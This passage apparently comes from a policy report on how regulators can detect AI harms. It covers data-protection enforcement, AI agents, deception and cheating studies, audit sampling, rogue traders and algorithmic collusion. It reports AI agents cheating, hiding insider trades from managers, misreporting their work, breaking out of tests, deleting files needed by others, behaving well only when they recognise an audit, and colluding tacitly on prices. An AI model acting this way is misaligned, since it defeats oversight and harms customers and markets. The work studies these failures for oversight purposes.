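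Italy offers the best comparison because the same authority, the Garante, applied the same law to two American companies that had no recognised European office when it acted. It acted against ChatGPT ten days after the bug, but took 25 months after the *New York Times* article to decide against Clearview, although it had urgent powers throughout. But many people in Italy used ChatGPT and could discuss it and report what went wrong, whereas people in Clearview's database did not know they were in it.

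ChatGPT's Italian users also gave the Garante leverage, because OpenAI wanted to keep that market and so had a reason to negotiate. Clearview had no European business that an order could threaten. ChatGPT's visibility shortened the detection lag D, and OpenAI's dependence on local users shortened the response lag R. DeepSeek was as visible as ChatGPT but less concerned about Italy, and the order against it only partly worked.

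Urgent powers were necessary, but an authority also has to be willing to use them. Other European authorities had the same law and access to the same news reports in March 2023, yet none blocked ChatGPT. Techdirt noted that Italy was also the first EU country to block DeepSeek, while the Irish authority was still asking for information. Both fast cases come from one unusually assertive authority, so they show what the GDPR allows more than what people can expect from it. Acting quickly also has drawbacks. The ChatGPT block left Italians without a popular service for about a month, and an authority that acts within days may be wrong about the facts.

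More important for AI, neither order uncovered a hidden failure. Users saw the ChatGPT bug on their own screens. Anyone could check whether OpenAI's website told people about the training data or whether the sign-up page asked for an age. OpenAI had described training on text from across the web in a research paper in May 2020, so the detection lag for that practice was nearly three years rather than four months.

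Researchers at the security company Wiz went looking for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems and found that one of its databases was open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of records, some containing users' chats. The consumer groups and the Garante had read DeepSeek's policies, which could show where the company said it kept its data but not whether that data was exposed.

### What authorities have said about AI agents

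The ICO promised in June 2025 to examine AI agents and published its report on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy points out. In it, the ICO holds that organisations remain legally responsible for the personal data their agents process.

The new risks in the ICO's report concern how well the GDPR's principles fit AI agents. An organisation must have a specific purpose for using personal data, but an agent with an open-ended task may seem to need a purpose so broad that it permits almost anything. An agent may look at more data than its task requires, or infer something sensitive, such as an illness, from shopping records. When several companies supply parts of the agent, it may be unclear which is legally responsible. A personal assistant that can read someone's email, calendar and bank account also brings together information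 that used to be kept separately.

These are mostly familiar breaches in a new setting. The report's summary does not list agents that deceive their users or coordinate with one another, which is reasonable for an authority that regulates personal data. But if an agent misreported which files it opened, the records that data protection relies on would be wrong, and a breach would look like compliance.

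One of the ICO's main findings is that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Two assistants that book the same flight may be treated differently in law because one can open only a calendar while the other can search a whole inbox. A technology-neutral law leaves such technical details to firms and supervisors, and a customer who receives the right ticket will not notice the difference.

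The ICO's plans for learning more depend largely on cooperation. They include workshops with industry, joint work with other British regulators and the data protection authorities of the G7 countries, and a "sandbox" in which firms can develop new products with the ICO's advice. The ICO (2026) also said that it would monitor developments throughout the year and work with companies to make sure they understood the law. Such work can reveal a risk before anyone is harmed, which did not happen in any of the five cases. But it will mainly reveal what careful and willing companies already know, and Clearview would not have taken part.

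## Can a regulator that watches outcomes notice a deceptive AI system?

An outcome-focused supervisor rarely sees a firm's results directly, so it reads the firm's records and asks for an explanation when something looks odd. An AI agent that handles a customer's case often also writes the file note and the manager's summary, and it may answer the auditor's questions. If those accounts are false, the supervisor judges the firm on incorrect information, even though it uses the right standard.

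AI deception means behaviour that serves a system's task or goal by leading people to a false belief about what the system did or why. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive, since a false record can mislead an inspector with or without intent.

### Harm that surfaces and harm that does not

Some deception ends in a loss that somebody is bound to notice. For example, an AI agent can conceal a losing investment only until the money is due. Other deception leaves the firm's figures unchanged or even improves them. An agent might falsely tell a customer that no cheaper insurance policy is available. The customer then buys a policy that works, rates the service highly and never complains.

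| What the agent conceals | What the firm's figures show | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A losing position | Normal profits until payment is due | Statements from the exchange or the other party |
| A trade on inside information | Higher profits than honest trading | Market data from before the news broke |
| A skipped identity check | A complete file | Access logs of the identity database |
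| A cheaper product | A sale and a satisfied customer | The recorded conversation, read beside the price list |
| The real reason for refusing a loan | A nearly normal refusal rate | The same application, repeated with one fact changed |

A revealing record exists in every row, but only a losing position forces anyone to look for it.

Users' public complaints about their AI agents fit this pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints, mostly from software forums, which an AI classifier sorted by type. The classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions, 87 as faked measurements and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and the people who write them are not a random sample of users. Faked measurements could be rare, or they could be underreported because a deleted file is easier to notice than a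 false figure, which users catch only if they check it.

### A trading agent with an inside tip

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on AI deception in finance. The researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4 the stock trader of a simulated firm that was doing badly and pressed for better results. The model then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It usually traded on the tip, even though it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. It also consistently hid the real reason for the trade in its reports to its manager, and nobody had instructed it to make the trade or hide the reason.

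A supervisor who looked only at the firm's results would have seen the trader's performance improve. Yet this deception would be among the easier ones to catch in a real market, because regulators routinely examine who bought shares just before a merger announcement. The tip also arrived as a message, which a regulated firm would normally have stored.

Other models behave differently in the same situation. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario and gave them to a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, which refused most of them. They also had 38 models play a party game in which a player with a secret role could win most easily by lying. The game had an unenforced law against lying, and every model lied at least once. Some models played only twice and none played more than 30 times, so the result shows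 that they can all lie but not how often they do. Lying in a party game is also weak evidence that a model would commit fraud, because people who lie in such games usually don't defraud their employers.

### How often do current models cheat?

Most of the recent evidence concerns cheating, which means reaching a goal in a way that the rules forbid or that the task was not meant to allow. Researchers call much of it reward hacking. It becomes deception when the system presents the result as honest work. Cheating is a particular problem for outcome-focused supervision because a successful cheat produces the result that the supervisor measures.

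Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. A model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time, although no instructions encouraged this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

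In one test, AISI made a configuration error that made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside, which did no damage but set off a security alert. The alert came from a security system unrelated to the test score, so anyone who saw only the score would have learned only that the model failed the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

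The widest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security start-up that began publishing its own safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and lists the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

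| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent freed the space, which was the outcome the user could measure, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

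The highest rate in the table is nearly eighty times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Two banks could therefore satisfy the same technology-neutral rule and file the same returns, yet run very different risks because they bought different models. A supervisor would not know about this difference without asking for each model's name and version.

How a firm sets its targets also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. A bank that judges an AI customer-service agent by the number of complaints sets a similar test, which the agent could pass by making it harder to complain.

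These percentages don't estimate how often a bank's agent deceives anyone. Researchers design such scenarios to tempt a model, and most involve programming or hacking, where there is often a score to inflate or an answer key to steal, which a mortgage application doesn't have. The rates are per run, which may contain hundreds of actions, rather than per decision about a customer. A bank would also add its own permissions and filters, and a person might approve the larger payments.

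The low rates, like the high ones, can't be assumed to apply in other settings. If a bank's agent handled a million cases a year and cheated in 0.8% of them, that would be 8,000 cases, but nobody knows the true number, which could be 8 or 80,000. To find out, researchers would need a large sample of real cases from deployed financial agents, with independent evidence of what happened in each.

### What is the agent's own account worth?

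The simplest way to find out whether an agent broke a rule is to ask it. When AISI asked models it had caught cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

Many models also write out their reasoning while they work, and an inspector could read this "chain of thought" instead. When AISI detected cheating, the chain of thought often did not mention it. In other cases the model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Such passages would help an investigator, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model did not cheat.

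An AI system can give a false account of its work without planning to deceive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models that misdescribe their work often show no sign beforehand of planning to do so. They typically write something bland, such as "Let me summarize what I've done." An inspector who searched a model's reasoning for a plan to deceive could therefore miss a false summary. Models that cheat more also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. Both habits may come from a general tendency to produce plausible text, though the evidence for this is weak.

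Google found by accident that a model's written reasoning can look better while its behaviour gets worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

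If those features track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who counted the model's admissions would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in admissions.

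Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A bank could easily make the mistake of doing so. Its compliance staff might correct an agent each time its notes mentioned something improper, and within a few months the notes would look clean even if the agent's behaviour had not improved. The finding is not evidence that Google's released model behaves this way. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

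Written reasoning may also become less informative for technical reasons. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model would be able to work partly outside the usual step-by-step sequence. If such a model misled a customer, investigators might have less written reasoning to examine. Less readable reasoning doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct, and a later Astra model has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

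Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute for watching outcomes. DeLeeuw and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each labelled by another AI system. Most features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive while the model lied in the party game, and turning such features up or down did not stop the lies. The tool worked better on the insider-trading prompts, where patterns across many unlabelled features distinguished the cases where the model traded from those where it refused, but a firm can learn whether its agent placed a trade without such a tool.

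AISI caught the cheating mainly because it had recorded what the models did. An automated monitor read the full sequence of actions, and staff checked transcripts by hand. This still misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the same warning about its own review of old test logs.

### Auditing an agent that may recognise the audit

Auditors have always dealt with unreliable accounts by checking a sample. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's decisions hide a breach, and that an auditor who examines such a decision always finds it. If *p* is the share of decisions with a hidden breach and *n* is the number that the auditor draws at random, the chance of finding at least one is

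1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.005, a check of 100 decisions has about a 39% chance of finding a breach. A check of 600, which takes a few weeks, has about a 95% chance. These chances barely change even if the agent has made a million decisions, because they depend on the size of the sample and not on the share of all decisions that it covers.

The assumption that the auditor recognises every breach is optimistic when the agent wrote the file. If the auditor spots only half of the hidden breaches in the sample, checking 600 decisions gives about a 78% chance of finding at least one, and raising that back to 95% requires checking about 1,200. A single bad file might also not alarm anyone. The sample of 600 contains three hidden breaches on average, and if 2% of decisions also contain ordinary mistakes, the auditor has to distinguish those three from about twelve ordinary mistakes.

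More checking can overcome those problems, but it cannot overcome an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a check. Let *r* be the share of checks that the agent recognises. The chance of finding a breach becomes

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If the agent recognises nine in ten checks, an auditor who samples 600 decisions has only about a 26% chance of detecting the deception, and would need to sample about 6,000 to reach 95%. If the agent recognises every check, *r* is 1 and the chance is zero for any sample size, so an auditor who tested a million decisions would wrongly report with high confidence that the agent is safe.

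Current models can often tell a test from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Both recognised tests more easily in transcripts of an agent at work than in chats. Models have improved greatly since then, and the human score is unlikely to be their limit.

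There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

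A model may also reason about its observers during ordinary work. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. Nobody had attacked or tricked the agent, and it broke an explicit rule even though its reasoning had identified the rule and a safe way to comply. It hid the breach from the user, and its reasoning discussed what evaluators would be able to see. This is one agent in one situation, but its designers had not built it to misbehave.

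An auditor can avoid much of the problem by reviewing a random sample of genuine decisions that the agent has already made. The agent had no way to know at the time which ones anybody would check, so *r* is close to zero. Invented test cases and announced inspections lack this protection, because the agent may recognise that it is being checked. However, a test lets the auditor see how the agent behaves, whereas a review of past decisions relies on the file, which the agent may have written. For such a review, the auditor therefore needs a record of events that did not come from the agent.

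### Is an agent any worse than a rogue trader?

Financial regulators have long dealt with deception. A rogue trader takes risks the employer has not authorised and hides them with false records, which is close to what people fear from a deceptive AI agent. Three of the best-known rogue trading cases have fairly clear dates.

| | Nick Leeson, Barings | Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | Kweku Adoboli, UBS |
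|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1992 | 2005 | October 2008 |
| First warning | January 1995, the Singapore exchange | November 2007, the Eurex exchange | 2011, back-office staff |
| Authority's recognition | 24 February 1995, Bank of England | 20 January 2008, Bank of France | September 2011, FSA |
| Effective restraint | February 1995, the trader fled | January 2008, the bank closed the positions | September 2011, the trader confessed |
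| Cost | £827 million and the bank's collapse | €4.9 billion | $2.3 billion |

In each case somebody else's records did not match the trader's. Leeson's losses forced Barings to keep sending cash to the exchange in Singapore. Société Générale asked a firm about trades that Kerviel had recorded with it, and the firm knew nothing of them. Such records are valuable because another organisation keeps them and has its own money at stake.

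These deceptions nevertheless lasted between two and a half and three years, so the cases do not reflect well on the method. But they are also the failures that became famous. Banks compare their trades with outside records every day, and a trader caught within days of inventing a trade gets little publicity.

An AI agent should in some ways be easier to investigate than Leeson was. A firm can log every message the agent receives and every action it takes, and rerunning a suspicious case many times can expose even rare misconduct. If an agent misbehaves in one out of 200 identical runs, investigators who repeat the case 600 times have about a 95% chance of seeing it. An exact copy of a real case also gives the agent no more evidence of a test than the original did, as long as the other systems it consults respond as they did the first time. Once investigators understand one false record,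 they can search every copy's logs for the same behaviour, which no bank could do with its traders.

These advantages depend on decisions the firm makes before anything goes wrong. It has to store the inputs and the model version. It also has to have a separate system write the log and keep it where the agent can't alter it, because an agent that kept its own log could falsify it, as Leeson did with his accounts.

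Some of the usual protections against dishonest staff work less well for AI agents. Banks separate the people who trade from the people who check the trades, partly because the checkers gain nothing from a colleague's fraud and may lose their jobs over it. If a bank has one agent check another, both may be copies of the same model and miss the same problems, or they might cooperate to deceive people. Fear of prison restrains most traders but not software, so deterrence has to work through the managers who deploy it.

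Banks often require traders to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to come to light while the trader is away. A bank could check an AI agent in a similar way by giving the agent's work to a different model for two weeks and comparing the results.

The comparison with rogue traders holds best where agents move money or securities, because every transaction involves another party, and supervisors can demand that party's records instead of relying on the agent's explanation. The comparison is much weaker for lending, advice and complaint handling, which are a large part of what the Consumer Duty covers. When an agent falsely tells a pensioner that no better annuity is available, the firm may have a recording of the conversation, but no other firm's accounts will show that the claim was false, because the pensioner never bought the better annuity.

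## Can it notice AI agents that coordinate without an agreement?

A supervisor who doubts what an AI agent told a pensioner about an annuity can compare the annuity's price with what other firms charge. The comparison is useless if the other firms also use agents and all of the agents have raised their prices, which can happen without anyone lying or agreeing to anything.

AI agents can act together in three ways. In tacit coordination, which economists usually call tacit collusion, several parties reach a mutually profitable result, such as high prices, without communicating or agreeing. In correlated behaviour, many systems act alike without coordinating because they share models, data or triggers. In deliberate joint wrongdoing, agents communicate to carry out a fraud or fix a price.

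| | Prices | Trades or sales | Messages | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | High, with a short price war after any cut | Firms pass up customers they could win | None between firms | High costs |
| Correlated behaviour | Sudden moves after the same news | Many firms buy or sell at once | None between firms | The news justified it |
| Deliberate joint wrongdoing | Depends on the scheme | Linked orders or payments | Plans and requests | Ordinary business contact |

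An investigator used to cases like LIBOR, where traders asked one another for favours in writing, will look for messages, but only deliberate wrongdoing is likely to produce them.

### Why two sellers might both keep prices high

Suppose that two sellers each pay £1 for an item and can charge either £1.47 or £1.92. Seller A's sales per round are

100 × e^((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1],

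where *a* and *b* are the two sellers' prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Under this formula a lower price wins many customers but not all of them. Seller A's profit per round is then:

| | B charges £1.92 | B charges £1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges £1.92 | £34 | £12 |
| A charges £1.47 | £37 | £22 |

If they meet only once, A earns more at £1.47 than at £1.92, whatever B charges. The same is true of B, so both charge £1.47 and earn £22 each. Now suppose they meet every day, and B answers a price cut with one round at £1.47 before going back to £1.92. If A cuts its price to £1.47, it earns £37 + £22 = £59 over two rounds, instead of the £68 it would have earned by staying at £1.92. Even A's most profitable cut, to about £1.66, earns only £41 + £22 = £63. As long as each seller expects the other to retaliate, both do best to keep their prices high.

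*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple algorithms would discover such strategies by themselves. It used the same kind of market, with 15 possible prices, and a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm kept a score for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round, which made 3,375 scores. The algorithm began by choosing prices at random, raised the scores of choices that led to profit immediately or later, and gradually settled on the prices with the highest scores.

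The researchers measured the result as a profit gain,

(π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit if a monopolist set both prices. The gain is 0% under full competition and 100% under perfect collusion. Across the settings they tried, it ranged from 70% to 90%. In the example above, a gain of 85% would give each seller about £32 a round.

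High prices might mean only that the algorithms had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, priced close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices up, although nobody had programmed the algorithms to retaliate.

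The researchers concluded that the algorithms "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Retaliation shows up in prices only after a firm cuts its price, and no firm does so where the threat of retaliation works. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities repeat the experiment, which an investigator could do by obtaining the algorithms and forcing a price cut. The authority would first need a reason to suspect those firms.

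### Language models need only a few hundred rounds

Q-learning needs very long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would reach high prices without it. They had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was an AI.

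The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. A compliance officer who read the two versions would probably approve both.

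In February 2026 the team repeated the test with the first version of the instructions and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a profit gain of about 43%. This is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions, but the two agents still overcharged substantially without being asked to.

The agents' notes partly explain their behaviour. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which made the agent set slightly higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. A keyword search might find those sentences, but an instruction to avoid drastic price cuts reads like ordinary business advice. Asking the model is no better, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead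 a seller to collude.

### Traders who hold back

In securities markets, the equivalent of charging a high price is trading less. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can buy a lot, which quickly pushes the price up, or buy a little and keep the profit on each share high. Several such traders earn more in total if they all buy only a little, but everyone else then trades at less accurate prices.

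Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated this with Q-learning traders that each received information about an asset's value, and other investors who traded without it. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Their method depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little, prices showed fairly clearly whether somebody had traded aggressively, and the algorithms responded to a sharp price move by trading aggressively themselves. This is the same kind of punishment the pricing algorithms used.

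When there was more random trading, prices no longer revealed who had done what, yet the algorithms still avoided aggressive trades because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm gave it a low score, stopped trying it and never found out that the loss was bad luck. If an aggressive trade made money through good luck, the algorithm gave it a high score, but then repeated it and corrected the score. Over time, the uncorrected errors made the algorithms more cautious. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". It is a problem for investigators because a test for retaliation would find none. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a related effect, in which learning algorithms become synchronised and keep prices high without monitoring their rivals.

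In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. This is a fair point about language, and competition law takes roughly the same position, but the lack of an agreement does not help the investors on the other side of the trades.

### How far do the simulations carry over?

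At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take ten days at one trade a second but 97 years at one price change an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that newer algorithms can settle on collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, but only 36% of simulations produced punishments strong enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Language models avoid the delay because they are trained before they are used to set prices. Slow learning is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss algorithmic collusion than it was in 2020.

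The number of sellers matters more. The profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all of this research concerns two sellers, whereas theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as firms are added. In Britain, the risk may therefore be greater for annuities, which only a handful of insurers sell, than for motor insurance, where dozens compete.

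Real markets are also messier than simulations, because new firms enter, costs change, and rivals use different software. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell to about 20% before recovering. A 2021 review, *Algorithmic collusion*, notes that some of the Q-learning results disappear when random noise is added, and that better learning algorithms might find it harder to collude in some cases. Individual pricing of loans and insurance is a further obstacle in much of retail finance, because a lender that cannot see a rival's quotes cannot easily punish a price cut.

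These objections make it hard to predict where tacit coordination will occur, so evidence from real markets is especially valuable.

### German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change within minutes to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, which passes the prices on to consumer apps. By mid-2017, pricing software that could learn from past sales and rivals' prices was widely available to stations.

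Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, set out to measure how the pricing software affected competition. They had price data but no list of the petrol stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour had changed abruptly, such as those that began changing prices more often or responding to rivals faster. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

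Comparing stations that use the software with those that don't could still mislead, because a station might buy it when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around one station.

| Local market | Change in margins, 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
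| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |
| All markets with competitors | Up 9% for adopting stations |

Where and when margins rose is more informative than how much they rose. If the software only predicted demand better, rather than weakening competition, a station with no competitors should have gained too. Assad and colleagues found gains only at stations with competitors and, in markets with two stations, only where both had the software. Margins also took about a year to rise, which fits algorithms that were learning. The version of the study published in 2024 keeps the main finding.

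Drivers had little chance of noticing. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% higher margin adds a little over 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price. Oil price changes regularly hide differences of that size.

The study does not prove that the algorithms punished price cuts, and it provides no direct evidence that any station broke the law. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and may have misclassified some. Drivers can also pay more simply because the software is fast. If a rival will match any price cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers, so a station has little reason to make it.

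A competition authority already had the necessary data, but finding the effect still took about three years and academics with an idea of what to look for. A register of stations using pricing software would have let the researchers skip their most uncertain step. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own agents to look for such patterns across firms, but somebody would still have to tell those agents which comparison to make.

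### What counts as an agreement?

Competition law mostly prohibits firms from acting together, not from charging high prices. The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. British and European law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which is looser but still involves some contact between firms. A petrol station that sees a rival's sign and matches the price has done nothing unlawful. This is sensible partly because courts can't easily order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Economists also long believed that people could seldom sustain high prices without talking, and the experiments undermine only this second reason.

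The example of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, shows how far existing law can extend. Competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and vacancies, and the software used the pooled data to advise each of them.

| | German petrol | RealPage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2017 | 2000s |
| First outside warning | 2020, working paper | October 2022, ProPublica |
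| Authority's recognition | No known finding against stations | November 2022, reported federal inquiry |
| Effective restraint | None known | From November 2025, settlement terms |
| Cost | Margins up 28% where both of two stations adopted | About $3.8 billion in 2023, by a White House estimate |
| Who found it | Academics | Journalists |

The Justice Department examined RealPage in 2017, when the company bought its largest competitor, and let the purchase go ahead. In August 2024 the department and eight states sued RealPage. They could use ordinary competition law because the landlords had each agreed to share private data with the same company, knowing that others did too. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to use rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old.

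Antitrust law covers less when competitors do not pool confidential data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another, and the court held that licensing it was not in itself a restraint of trade.

Two states have since gone further. A New York law in force since December 2025 bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents, even if the software uses only public data. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into following its recommendations, and it makes it easier to bring a case to court. Both laws target software that several competitors share. They probably wouldn't cover two landlords whose separate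 agents learned from public rents to stop undercutting each other.

The requirement of an agreement applies equally to people, so technology neutrality does not cause this gap. In Britain, the FCA can still study a market and refer it to the Competition and Markets Authority, which can impose remedies without proving an agreement. The Consumer Duty also requires a firm's prices to be reasonable for what customers get. But a firm may support its assessment of fair value by comparing its prices with those of similar products, and each firm will pass that comparison if every firm's agent has raised prices.

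### Herding without a plan

People can act alike without intending the collective result. Reed and colleagues see a new danger in agents that act alike, and claim that, by contrast, "Correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional", which is wrong if taken literally. The savers who queued outside Northern Rock each meant to withdraw their own money, but they did not mean to cause a run. In September 2022, falling government bond prices triggered demands for cash from many British pension funds with similar borrowing arrangements, so they had to sell bonds at the same time. None wanted the others to sell, but their combined sales lowered prices further, until the Bank of England stepped in to buy.

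Reed and colleagues add that competition and competition law deter correlation among people, so they may have had cartels in mind. Their claim is reasonable for cartels, but herding is different, and financial regulators have long known about it. A better question is whether shared AI models would make herding worse.

Suppose 20 banks each use an agent with a 5% chance of misreading a certain kind of news report as a reason to sell. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more agents misread the same report is about one in 90 million. If ten banks use the same model, and their agents therefore all misread a report or all read it correctly, the chance is 5%. Each bank would report a 5% error rate in either case, so a supervisor who examined the banks separately could not tell the two situations apart.

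*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about markets, which can produce good prices even when individual traders are foolish, provided the traders' mistakes are independent and cancel out. Agents built on one model may not meet that condition.

The 5% figure is an extreme case, because banks that use the same model give it different instructions, data and limits. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how closely their actions are linked and how many firms rely on the same suppliers. The paper offers a framework, not measurements, and nobody yet knows how similar banks' agents are in practice. One advantage of sharing a model is that the supplier can correct a known mistake for every bank at once, whereas no one could have corrected the habits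 of every pension fund manager in 2022.

### When agents can talk to each other

Agents that exchange messages can go beyond tacit coordination. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but they point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models colluded through other channels. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. An investigator who looked only for equal prices could miss this, because firms that no longer compete for the same customers don't need to match prices.

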